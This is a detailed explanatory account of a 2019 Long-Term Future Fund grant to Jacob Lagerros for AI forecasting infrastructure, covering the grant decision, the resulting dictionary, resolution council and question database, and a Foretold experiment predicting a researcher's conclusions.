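# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Jacob Lagerros for forecasting infrastructure

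## The project, the $27,000 grant and the reasons given for it

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced a $27,000 grant to Jacob Lagerros for a forecasting project. Lagerros wanted to give people who study existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, help from very accurate forecasters without taking much time. The LTFF is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Donors pay into the fund, and a small committee recommends grants to projects that might improve the long-term future. In 2019 the committee members were volunteers with other jobs, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, had to approve their recommendations before any money was paid.

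A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely something is to happen, such as a 70% chance that a certain law will pass by December. A single forecast can hardly be right or wrong, but over many forecasts anyone can check whether the events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Forecasters call this match calibration. The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran large forecasting tournaments and found that a small group of participants stayed among the most accurate from year to year. He and his colleagues named them superforecasters. Forecasting platforms are websites that collect many people's probabilities on the same questions, combine them into a joint forecast, and score each person once the answers are known.

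### What Lagerros asked for

By early 2019 Lagerros, who writes online as jacobjacob, had spent about three years in the EA community and had recently dropped out of a master's programme. He proposed a private platform where AI safety and policy researchers would have "direct access to a base of superforecaster-equivalents", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's account of the grant round, *April 2019* (2019). The term means people who forecast about as well as superforecasters but never earned the title in a tournament. The platform would also give useful work to "aspiring EAs with smaller opportunity costs but excellent calibration".

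The proposal depends on a difference in opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could do with the same hour. Talented students with good calibration have more time to spare than established safety researchers, who have little. If a student can work out a sound probability for some future development, the researcher only has to pose the question and read the answer. The fund published only part of the application, and that part has no budget, list of interested researchers or measure of success.

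Two funders had backed the project before. EA Grants, a CEA programme, paid Lagerros a half-time salary, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gave a grant for direct project expenses. The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes BERI as a US public charity, founded by Andrew Critch in 2017, that offers free services and support to university groups working on existential risk. Lagerros then moved to full-time work because he saw no other way to build something great, and during the change he ran into what he called "logistical issues with other grantmakers". He explained these in his application, but the fund did not publish the explanation.

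So he asked the LTFF for food, board, travel and "runway", a startup term for how long a person can keep working before the money runs out. He argued that more runway would let him make "more risk-neutral decisions" over the next 12 months or so. He meant that he could choose what looked best on average, even if it might fail, and take up opportunities he had not planned for. Over a year, $27,000 is $2,250 a month. According to the application, the LTFF money would support Lagerros himself, while BERI's money would cover the project's direct costs. This division was not strict, because grantees in this round could spend their money on their project however they chose, within CEA's legal limits.

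### The sum within the round

The fund paid $875,150 to 21 grantees in this round, and Lagerros received about 3% of that. His was the sixth-smallest grant, a little under the median of $30,000. Two other forecasting projects received $70,000 each. One was Ozzie Gooen's forecasting application, Foretold, and the other was Anthony Aguirre's expansion of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The three grants total $167,000, about 19% of the money. Including Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy would raise the share to 22.5%, though she was not building a platform.

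The committee had recommended $923,150 for 23 projects, according to the version of the report that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The final total was $48,000 lower because CEA did not fund two of the grants. One, for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The other would have bought books as prizes for mathematics olympiads, but a private donor paid for them before CEA had decided. CEA approved Lagerros's grant for the full recommended amount.

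The fund's own page gives the round a payout date of 21 March 2019, but Lagerros probably did not get his money that day. The forum version was online by 9 April, when other posts on the site began linking to it, and the fund stated there that every grant still awaited CEA's checks. For the next round, the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) has a payout date of 31 August, but the fund wrote in it that most of the money had already gone out. The payout date is therefore more useful as a label for a round than as a record of bank transfers, and this evidence shows only that Lagerros was paid some time after the forum post appeared.

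The committee chose from about 100 applications. It took applications for a month, then reopened for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up Lagerros's grant for the committee, described the selection in the Long-Term Future Fund comment thread. Each member and two advisers scored each application from −5 to +5, mostly on their own, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The committee then held video meetings on every application with at least one supporter, and members contacted references and some applicants. Almost every successful project ended with at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

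Some members disliked the result, and Habryka agreed that the method favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. Halfway through the review, they tried another method. Each member proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, largely at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed a grant, and how to spend a further 45%. The committee added up the members' proposals for the 45% until the money ran out. The two methods gave nearly the same list, with one grant added and one dropped, and the committee used the second. It did not publish the scores. Given how the first method worked out, Lagerros's project probably had a second strong supporter besides Habryka, but the public documents do not show whether it did.

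### Habryka's reasons

Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong and later became Lagerros's colleague, named three factors behind the recommendation. About the project's merits, he wrote only that his reasons were much like those for funding Gooen and Aguirre. He added that he had not had time to explain his general thinking on forecasting platforms for any of the three grants, and he pointed readers to his comments on Gooen for a short version.

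Habryka began those comments by saying that the whole field of people trying to improve the long-term future is confused about what counts as progress and which problems most need solving. He thought that progress requires many people to be able to work on the same problems and record their findings, and that better online platforms could bring large gains for little effort. Forecasting platforms had already shown promise. He cited Tetlock's work as evidence that a simple prediction platform can outperform government institutions such as the CIA. He also cited Robin Hanson's older work on prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities.

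Habryka's biggest concern was that people might not use the product. A team at Trike Apps had built PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, but struggled to attract users. Habryka thought Gooen's previous project, Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution, was well made, but it had faltered for lack of users and industry interest. He did not think this concern was decisive. He wrote that there would be many failures on the way to good platforms, and that the Good Judgment Project, which grew out of Tetlock's research, seemed to keep a consistently high number of forecasters.

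By Aguirre's count, Metaculus had about 10,000 registered accounts and more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions. Habryka worried that nobody worked on the platform full time and that it competed with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project. Aguirre had asked for $150,000 and got less than half. In the platform's favour, Habryka mentioned that its team readily helped organisations working on existential risk, and he gave Lagerros as an example. The team was helping Lagerros and his collaborator Ben Goldhaber set up a private copy of the site for questions about AI. This became Metaculus AI, for which the two men went on to write tools and questions.

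Only part of this reasoning applies to Lagerros's project. Tetlock's findings support its premise that very accurate forecasters exist and that a track record can identify them. But his tournaments mostly asked about political and economic events whose outcomes would be known within months. Safety researchers often want to know about developments that are years away, or that nobody has yet defined well enough to forecast.

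The concern about users is also different for a private service, which needs a few dozen good forecasters and some researchers who will keep asking them questions, rather than thousands of visitors. It needs both groups at the same time, because forecasters lose interest without real questions and researchers stop asking if the answers come late or change nothing. Habryka did not discuss this. Lagerros looked stronger than Metaculus on Habryka's other worry, since he had just left his degree to work on the project full time.

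The second factor was Lagerros's record. Habryka credited him with competently co-directing EAGxOxford 2016, an EA conference, and with writing several thoughtful essays on LessWrong. This is fair evidence that he could organise people and reason in public, both of which the project required. It doesn't show skill in forecasting or software, and Habryka did not claim that it did.

For the third factor, Habryka relied on other people's judgement. Lagerros's work seemed useful to him, and it already had funding on the recommendation of BERI and of the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University. Lagerros was also working with Gooen and the Metaculus team, whom Habryka was excited about. These probably amount to fewer than four independent endorsements, because Gooen mentioned in the comment thread that he was doing his own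 forecasting work as part of his research at FHI, whose programme had recommended the project. Nothing in the thread suggests that he influenced that recommendation.

### Relying on other funders' checks

Habryka also said that he "did not assess the grant in detail". He explained that Lagerros had applied only because of logistical complications elsewhere. FHI and BERI had already investigated the project more closely, so Habryka was happy for the LTFF to "pick up the slack".

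There is a good case for not repeating BERI's work. Habryka estimated in the thread that checking an applicant whom nobody on the committee knew took at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. Doing that for the whole pool would have added 250 to 500 hours to a review that lasted about a month and already required roughly 80. Rechecking applicants BERI had evaluated would have taken time from those whom no funder had examined, and Habryka said he had passed over some plans that seemed good because he could not assess the people behind them. The grant was also small, and if the trouble really was logistical, a refusal could have stalled a project that other funders had already judged worth supporting.

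However, the earlier funders had made narrower decisions. BERI decided whether to pay project expenses and EA Grants whether to pay a half-time salary, so neither decision shows whether a full-time year was worth another $27,000. Habryka also did not report what FHI and BERI had found, or what doubts they had. In the same round, before funding the AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, he consulted Nicole Ross of EA Grants and published her concerns next to his own. He listed no concerns about Lagerros's project, although he had set out to explain his biggest hesitations about each grant.

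The fund's reliance on BERI is a further difficulty because, by Habryka's estimates, BERI had less time to assess each dollar than the LTFF did. Elsewhere in the thread, he guessed that BERI had about two people assessing grants full time and gave away around $5 million a year. He argued that the LTFF could assess its grants more thoroughly, per dollar, than almost any other funder in the field. A commenter objected that BERI was little more than two years old and that its grantmaking had been too uneven for a yearly figure to mean much.

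The decision looks like a reasonable use of the LTFF's limited time, but it is weak evidence about the project. Donors could fairly conclude that BERI and the FHI programme thought well of Lagerros's plan. The LTFF's approval adds little to that, because the fund largely adopted their judgment.

### What the commenters made of it

The forum post drew more than 180 comments, several of them about personal connections. One commenter regretted that living near a committee member, or otherwise knowing one, seemed to be a key part of getting a grant. Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written up. He said that referrals from people the committee trusted counted a good deal, as did good judgement shown in public, for instance in discussions on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Another commenter thought that a fund should not appoint managers who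 lack the time to vet strangers, and suggested that managers who could not do so judge proposals blind. Habryka replied that few people had both the judgement and the time, and that for plans requiring real skill he would expect grants based on the application alone to do more harm than good on average.

Lagerros fits the pattern that worried these commenters. He had spent three years in the community, had published essays on the site that Habryka worked on, and had two institutions to vouch for him. The committee was short of time, and an equally able outsider with the same plan would have needed five or ten hours of checking. Habryka declared possible conflicts of interest in other write-ups, including one for a grantee who lived in his house, but none for Lagerros.

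Only one commenter specifically criticised the $27,000 grant, as part of a longer list. The commenter thought Lagerros, Gooen and Metaculus were small companies and asked why the fund gave them grants instead of investing in them. Someone pointed out in reply that only Metaculus was a company. Habryka added that Gooen's project might work best as a non-profit and that it could be legally difficult for the fund to own a stake in someone else's organisation.

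Another commenter audited the whole round and set aside four grants, worth $138,000, as disputed: the olympiad books, two grants totalling $40,000 to people without a concrete project, and the $70,000 for Metaculus. Lagerros's grant was not among them. The audit did record a complaint that several similar forecasting projects might duplicate each other, which could be read as including his. The complaint is weaker in his case because he planned to use what the others were building. Metaculus was supplying his private site, and he later ran an experiment on Gooen's Foretold. The bigger risk was that all three projects would fail if researchers turned out not to want forecasts.

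The same audit praised the fund for finding projects that neither individual donors nor larger grantmakers would have identified or funded. It counted 20 of the 23 recommendations as projects of this kind, excluding only three established organisations. Lagerros's project was among the 20, but it doesn't fit the description because EA Grants and BERI had both found it first.

When asked about follow-ups, Habryka wrote that the committee did not have time for them and that he expected to review how a past grant had gone if its recipient applied again.

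## Tools for writing and settling questions about AI

In August 2019 Lagerros and Goldhaber, working through Parallel, LLC, began publishing free tools for anyone who wanted to forecast AI. Their series page on the EA Forum, *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, lists a dictionary, a council of judges and a database of questions. After about a year of AI forecasting, they were convinced that writing good questions was a large part of the difficulty. Forecasters call this work operationalisation, or turning a vague question into one whose answer people can later determine.

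Their main example was take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world. "Will there be a slow take-off?" is an important question, but nobody could score the answers. A more precise version is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one year. This keeps most of the meaning, but the answer may be so far off that ordinary forecasting methods are no help. They work better for a nearer question, such as whether a program would match AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, by the end of 2020 using less than $10,000 of publicly available computing. But the answer would be little evidence about take-off.

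Lagerros and Goldhaber also expected AI forecasting to need a great many questions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, had about 140 articles in its archive. They assumed that this was a tenth of what the group needed, and that each article held between 1 and 30 uncertain claims worth forecasting. That gives 1,400 articles and 1,400 to 42,000 claims. The Good Judgment Project had answered roughly 500 questions in four years, and at that pace it would take 11 years to answer 1,400 questions and more than 300 to answer 42,000. Both assumptions are guesses, and Lagerros and Goldhaber accepted that forecasters could skip the less important claims. But a single question could take many hours to write, and each forecasting project was starting from scratch. They wanted projects to reuse one another's work so that each extra question would take little effort.

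### The AI Forecasting Dictionary

Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* lists 24 terms, most of them with examples and non-examples. It defines a job as "automatable" at a given time if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the median employee's cost. Unless a question writer specifies otherwise, the date of automation is the first time a machine crosses this threshold. The dictionary gives elevator operator as an example as of 2019, and ambulance driver and epidemiologist as non-examples. A job can count as automatable even if employers have not replaced anyone, as long as machines could do every part of it. Self-driving trucks that could not load or unload would therefore make most freight trucking automatable, but not the work of drivers for home-moving companies.

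The cost limit is so loose that a machine replacing someone who costs $50,000 a year could cost $500 million a year. The definition therefore covers what is technically possible, whether or not any employer would pay for it. It also depends on the Dictionary's entry for "job", which means an occupation listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2019 the Bureau had no category for machine learning, and the Dictionary lists "machine learning developer" as an example of something that is not a job.

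A forecaster who uses the Dictionary adds a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.3.0" to the end of a question. If someone later improves a definition, readers can use the tag to look up the wording that applied when people made their forecasts. Writers put a caret (^) after a term when they mean something different from the standard entry. Parallel wanted forecasters on the same question to be forecasting the same thing, and was not trying to make AI researchers agree on the true meaning of their terms.

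Lagerros and Goldhaber had not decided how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), probably the most important term in the field. Parallel's *Open Problems* lists four options: number the competing definitions, pick one, replace the term with narrower ones, or arrange terms in a tree where narrow definitions inherit from broad ones. The gap affects other entries, such as the one on comprehensive AI services, which refers to AGI "as defined above" although the Dictionary has no entry for AGI.

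The numbers in definitions caused a similar problem. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) could mean outperforming workers in 95% of occupations, but a threshold of 90% or 99% would give a very different forecast. One proposal would let question writers set the numbers, as in HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), whose inputs are the share of occupations, the months of training and the cost multiple.

### The Resolution Council

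Some questions stay hard to settle even when every term is defined. For these, Parallel set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of researchers with technical expertise in AI. It planned to start with at least five members and perhaps grow to 20 or more. Members had to be at least PhD students, and Parallel wanted them to come from a range of organisations and technical fields. They would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Parallel estimated that each batch of questions would take a member five to nine hours, including overheads. Members would receive a symbolic payment for this work.

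The best argument for the council is an example about Othello. A forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program would reach a superhuman level at the game purely by playing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, very plausibly could have done this. But Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote that nobody had bothered to build such an Othello player, so the forecast would have been strictly wrong, though right about the technology. To score well, the forecaster would have had to consider who might take up Othello as a project, which is much less interesting than how fast AI was improving.

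They proposed a counterfactual question instead: if someone ran the experiment with 2020 technology and a set amount of resources, would success seem more than 95% likely? Only experts can judge that. Another drawback is that the answer is "no" even if the experts are 90% sure the program would work. Forecasters then have to predict how confident the judges will be as well as what AI can do.

The council would also compare results across different tests. If researchers moved to a new version of the video game Dota 2, members could judge whether a new program was as impressive as OpenAI Five, which played the old version. They would settle what disputed terms mean, for example by deciding how much "hard-coded domain knowledge" a program may have and still count as learning from first principles.

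Finally, some questions would be about a judge's opinion, such as how plausible a named researcher will find a given safety research agenda in three years. Lagerros and Goldhaber thought such questions could be powerful, but only if the judge's opinion tracked something important and was not easier to predict than the underlying facts. Lagerros later tried a version of this on Foretold.

Metaculus already had a question that might have benefited from such a panel. In June 2018 a user, Anthony (2018), posted *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, about a contest in which programs work out what the pronouns in a sentence refer to. The question attracted 77 forecasters, and at the end of 2020 Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous". A panel could perhaps have judged progress from results on similar tests.

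### The question database and its failure modes

The database contained 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed rules for resolving them and spreadsheets of relevant data. Many came from the pair's work on Metaculus AI, and several had forecasts there. In the Metaculus discussion topic for suggesting questions, the team asked users for rough ideas and offered to write the exact conditions itself, or to write several related questions if one could not cover an idea. Other questions came from a set published by BERI and from the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field. Parallel often spent a long time improving the resolution conditions for these questions.

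Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* describes six ways a question can fail to capture what its writer wanted to know.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings | "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" |
| Underspecification | The rules do not cover some possible outcomes | Software transcribes speech better than people in some settings but worse in most others |
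| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention | A government nationalises a carmaker to save its factories, and the carmaker happens to own a self-driving car lab |
| Trivial pathways | The answer depends mostly on something irrelevant | A superhuman player of the game Angry Birds depends on whether anyone with money and skill bothers to build one |
| Badly set parameters | The chosen number leaves little uncertainty | Whether global investment in AI research will be below $100 trillion |
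| Bad incentives | An untruthful forecast gets the best score | Whether the world will end in 2024, since nobody could collect the reward for a high forecast |

They took their standard for good questions from Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance. Let E be the important event and Y the measurable target in the question. A good indicator has P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1, so the target is rarely reached without the event, and P(Y | E) ≈ 1, so the event rarely happens without the target being reached. The carmaker example violates the first condition, and the Othello example violates the second because AI gained the ability without the target being reached.

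The database also had a rating for how well each question avoided these failures. One that Parallel rated "high" was whether a neural model would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It came from a 2019 DeepMind paper that tested several neural networks on mathematics problems. On a 40-question exam they all got around 35% right, according to Synced (2019), a news site about AI. The answer would be "yes" in any of these cases:

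- A credible report showed a neural model scoring 70% or more on the DeepMind paper's task suite.
- A council of experts judged it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
- A neural model did something on another benchmark that the council judged equally impressive, with 95% confidence.

These rules deal with the Othello problem and with researchers switching to another test. But "task suite" is unclear, since it could mean the 40 exam questions or the much larger dataset that DeepMind introduced in the same paper. The "high" rating also depended on a working council, because without one only the DeepMind test could produce a "yes".

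Lagerros and Goldhaber admitted another weakness, for which they had no good general remedy. The program with the best score on a benchmark may have done well partly because of that benchmark's quirks, so picking the top score tends to overstate progress in mathematics.

No public record shows how the question was resolved. In March 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported that larger language models were not solving MATH, a new set of competition problems. The problems are harder than school exams, so the result does not rule out a score of 70% on DeepMind's test, but it makes it less likely that a council would have been 95% sure of success a few months earlier.

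### Who paid for the tools, and who used them

The Dictionary came out on LessWrong on 8 August 2019, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The council and the database followed as the second and third parts of the series.

The Dictionary's site names only BERI as its funder, and the council's sign-up form mentions a BERI grant. But on his forum profile, jacobjacob credited both the LTFF and BERI for his work on forecasting infrastructure, and called the grants "counterfactually important" for much of his writing. This fits the division of costs in his application. The LTFF can therefore take some credit for the tools, though some of the work on them predates its grant.

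The clearest evidence of use is on Metaculus AI, where forecasters worked on several of the database's questions and helped improve their wording. There is very little other evidence. Parallel released the Dictionary early to get feedback, but the announcement drew no comments on LessWrong or the EA Forum. According to the site's FAQ, David Manheim was developing the Dictionary further, but in January 2026 the site still offered v0.3.0, the launch version. The EA Forum's *AI forecasting* page lists the Dictionary among its references, but there is no public evidence that another forecasting platform adopted it.

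There is even less evidence of the council's work, and no verdict from it has come to light. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* form told applicants that they would hear within a week whether the council could take their question, and that public requests would appear in a database. Four years later, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, included many questions worded for a "resolution council". A version on the EA Forum, *Long list of AI questions*, noted that this wording would help if someone had a council willing to resolve the questions. Parallel's council was probably no longer operating by then.

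The tools may have been little used because they did not address what was holding forecasting back. In *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, a transcript that Lagerros posted, the LessWrong user Vaniver argued that prediction markets were already fairly easy to run and that organisations failed to adopt them for other reasons, so better infrastructure might not help. But the need for clear questions remained. Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, later guessed that fewer than 5% of questions on the prediction market Polymarket ended in dispute, but thought AI questions on Metaculus and the similar site Manifold were "a lot worse".

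### Automated question writing

A commenter on the Vaniver conversation thought that neural networks might help turn vague predictions into precise ones, but not within ten years. They were doing so about six years later. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that wrote 1,499 usable questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025. That is three times as many as the Good Judgment Project answered in four years, and just above the low end of Lagerros and Goldhaber's estimate.

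The system started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Language models that could search the web used them to draft 14,073 rough questions, then added exact conditions to each. Other models checked every question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and the system kept only those with the top rating on all three. About 11% were left after duplicates were removed. In January 2026 three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled the cases where they disagreed.

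To check the results, an expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors. The expert also thought three questions should have been annulled because they had no valid answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, against roughly 8% on Metaculus. But with a sample of only 100, the true figure could be from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. In a separate review, forecasters rejected 8.1% of a sample as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

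Machines can also produce forecasts cheaply. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on these questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect. Forecasting 29% for every question, which was the overall share of "yes" answers, would have scored about 0.21. However, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professional forecasters had beaten the bot team in every comparison to date.

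This does much to solve the problem of cost, at least for questions about current events. All 1,499 questions were due to resolve within about three months, and none of the 12 topics that Bosse and colleagues found among them was AI. Their system kept only questions that a machine could almost certainly resolve from published sources, so it would probably have discarded those that Parallel wanted its council to judge, such as what a lab could have built or how promising a research agenda seems. The system could produce many more questions like the one about StarCraft, but someone would still have to work out which of them are informative about take-off.

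## The Foretold experiment in predicting a researcher's conclusions

In December 2019 Lagerros, Goldhaber, Gooen, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Nuño Sempere published an experiment in which a group of forecasters tried to predict Van Nostrand's research conclusions. Van Nostrand writes a blog series called "Epistemic spot checks". For each post she picks claims from the first few chapters of a book and investigates them to decide whether the book is worth her time. The team chose her because she had a reputation for reliable work across many subjects, and because forecasters could study more than ten of her earlier evaluations.

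*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes the set-up and results, and *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) covers the team's reasons and difficulties. In both posts the team credited BERI and the LTFF for funding. It did not say how much came from each, or whether the LTFF money came from Lagerros's grant or the one Gooen received in the same round for Foretold.

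In this experiment a single evaluator did the job of the Resolution Council, and the forecasters predicted her judgement instead of the underlying fact.

### Amplification

The team called its method amplification, after AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that people can still supervise. In Christiano's scheme, a person works with several copies of an AI model to answer harder questions than she could alone. A new model learns to imitate their joint answers, and the cycle repeats with the better model. The team borrowed the idea of predicting a trusted person's judgement and checking only a random sample of the predictions, but used human forecasters instead of a model. The experiment's stated aim was a practical method that EA organisations could soon use. The team ran only one round, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether repeated cycles would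 work.

Random sampling might let the method cover more claims than an evaluator has time to study. Suppose she can study 8 out of 100. Forecasters who knew which 8 would ignore the rest, so she chooses them at random after the forecasters have finished. Each claim then has an 8% chance of affecting their pay, which gives them a reason to work on all 100.

This saves the evaluator's time but not money. A forecaster's expected pay for a claim is the prize multiplied by the chance that the evaluator studies it. Going from 8 claims in 10 to 8 in 100 cuts that chance to a tenth, so prizes would have to be ten times as large to keep the same incentive. The team acknowledged this, writing that the method moves the bottleneck from a few researchers to prize money and competent forecasters. In the experiment, Van Nostrand judged 8 of 10 claims, so forecasters could expect most of their work to count.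 Nobody tested whether they would try as hard if each claim had only an 8% chance of being judged.

### How Foretold works

The forecasters worked on Foretold, which Gooen opened to EA and LessWrong users as a semi-public beta in October 2019 (Gooen, 2019, *Introducing Foretold.io*). Foretold's users entered a whole probability distribution, a curve that spreads their belief over all the possible answers, whereas most forecasting sites ask for a single number, such as 79%. In the comments on that post, Gooen described Metaculus as one well-tuned workflow for a single long list of questions, and Foretold as a place to experiment with forecasting methods. Foretold's users could easily create private communities with their own questions, and anyone could host or adapt the code.

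For numerical questions, such as what percentage of the British wage a French worker earned before the Industrial Revolution, the team used a distribution over possible answers. For claims that were either true or false, the distribution covered how confident Van Nostrand might be after further research. For example, she might be 60% confident in a claim now, but expect that ten more hours of research could leave her anywhere between 40% and 85%.

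The experiment used Foretold's logarithmic scoring rule, which Lagerros explained and derived in *Foretold scoring* (2019). In the simplest case, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that she can expect the best score by stating her real belief.

In the comments, a member of the team explained how such a rule can turn a tournament into a prediction market by paying each forecaster the difference between her score and the previous forecaster's. Suppose the current forecast is 50% and she changes it to 80%. With logarithms in base 2, she gains 0.68 if the event happens and loses 1.32 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 80%, her expected gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28. If she believes it is 50%, her expected loss from the same change is 0.32.

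### The steps of the experiment

Before the main experiment, the team ran two small pilots on books about the end of the Roman Empire. Van Nostrand described the first, on Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome*, in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), and the second, on Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*, in *Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019). In the second, she spent 10 to 45 minutes on each question and then gave distributions for what she would think after 10 hours. The combined forecasts in these pilots predicted her answers quite poorly. The forecasters put in only about a tenth of the effort they later put into the main experiment.

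Van Nostrand took 10 claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of technology and industry in Western Europe since 1750, and added one about the book's overall reliability. She rated each claim's importance to the book's thesis from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes per claim on an initial estimate, called her prior.

Nineteen forecasters from a mailing list then had a few weeks to predict what she would think after about 45 minutes of research. The team had recruited them at EA-related events and on other forecasting platforms. Some forecast about as well as superforecasters, while others had less experience but were good with numbers. They could see her prior and the current average of the group's forecasts, and many wrote comments explaining their reasoning. Each received a base fee and a bonus for beating the average, with more weight on the important claims. After seeing the results,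 the team doubled the payments because its scoring had been too harsh.

Next, Van Nostrand used a random number generator to pick 8 of the 10 claims, and spent an average of 45 minutes on each. The team gave her the forecasters' sources and arguments with the probabilities and overall opinions removed. For example, one commenter had discussed whether British law before industrialisation was friendlier to industry than the law on the Continent. The team cut the opening judgement that it probably was, but kept the point that the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had weakened the monarchy and strengthened merchants. Once Van Nostrand had settled on an answer, she could read every forecast and revise her answer, but she never revised one.

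Finally, she checked her own consistency. She chose two of the eight claims at random and studied each for three more hours, doubling her research time. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new answers. The team judged her highly consistent. This suggests that she turned her beliefs into numbers in a stable way, but she did new research on only two claims, and consistency doesn't show that her answers were correct.

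The team later ran a slightly different version with a comparison group from Positly, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks. These crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for each of the top three.

### What the scores mean

The team averaged each group's final forecasts and scored the result against Van Nostrand's conclusions. The 19 forecasters from the mailing list had an average log score of about −0.5. The crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own priors both scored around −4.

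*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* compares a score of −0.5 to giving a 70% chance to something that happens, and −4 to giving it about 5%. These figures fit base-2 logarithms, where 2^−0.5 is 0.71 and 2^−4 is 0.0625, or about 6%. A team member wrote the rule with natural logarithms in the comments, but those would give 61% and 2%. The gap of 3.5 points means the network group gave about 11 times as much probability to the outcome, since 2^3.5 is 11.3. This is only a guide to the size of the scores, because the team was comparing one distribution with another, which is more complicated than scoring a yes-or-no forecast.

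To find out whether the forecasts were worth their cost, the team calculated a benefit-cost ratio:

benefit-cost ratio = (forecasters' information gain ÷ evaluator's information gain) ÷ (forecasters' cost ÷ evaluator's cost)

The team estimated that a forecast from the network group cost 120% as much as an answer from Van Nostrand. The group's information gain relative to cost was about 73% of hers, so its forecasts must have provided about 88% (0.73 × 1.20) of what she learned from her research. The team also gave the 73% figure as 72%, which would make the group's share 86%.

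The calculation behind that share treats the mean of her final distribution as the true answer. Let S be the log score that a distribution earns if this answer is correct. Then, with extra weight for important claims:

share of information gain = (S of forecasters − S of her prior) ÷ (S of her final answer − S of her prior)

A share of 1 would mean that the forecasters' average was as good as her final answer, and a share of 0 that it was no better than her prior. The published log scores give a similar figure. If her final answer has a perfect score of 0, the network group covered 3.5 of the 4 points between her prior and that score, a share of 0.875. The match is partly luck, because the log scores compare the forecasts with her whole distribution, while the share uses only its mean.

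The crowdworkers' ratio was negative because they gave less probability to the mean of her final answer than her own prior had. On this measure, their forecasts would have been less informative than her three-minute guesses. Yet their average log score was slightly better than her prior's. The team thought the crowdworkers were worse at finding the mean but sometimes better at matching the whole distribution, probably because averaging their forecasts had widened the curve.

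### How strong the result is

The team called its work an exploration and wrote that no single result was very robust. It made several decisions during the work and added the crowdworkers only after the first group had finished. It also published all the data, which reduces the risk that it reported only favorable results.

The evidence that the network group did better than the crowdworkers is mixed. The team's 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' average scores overlapped for roughly 80% to 90% of the experiment. But the network group scored higher on all eight judged claims. If the groups had been equally good, the chance that one of them would win on all eight would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 1 in 128. So the difference is probably real, at least for these people and this book.

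Its cause is much less clear. The network group put in more effort and knew whose opinions it was predicting. The team had not told the crowdworkers that Van Nostrand chose the claims and would judge them. The crowdworkers also never used Foretold's more complex curves, which let a forecaster keep some probability on unlikely answers and avoid very bad scores. So the experiment can't separate forecasting skill from time, information and familiarity with the software.

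The comparison with Van Nostrand's priors is open to a similar doubt, because a score of −4 suggests that her three-minute estimates were much too confident. Most of the network group's gain came from the first two forecasts on each question. The team offered three possible reasons: one of the best forecasters usually went first, later forecasters stayed close to the visible average, or the main benefit came from adding uncertainty, which takes only two or three forecasts. If the third is right, the team could have captured much of the benefit by flattening Van Nostrand's priors, without asking anyone else. The team noticed that mixing the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them, but did not report how well her flattened priors would have done.

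The early gains also suggest that the team paid for more forecasts than it needed. If all 19 people had answered every question at equal cost, two of them would have cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. Getting more than half of the 0.88 gain at that price would mean a benefit-cost ratio above 3. This calculation is optimistic because a future group might not have one of its best forecasters go first.

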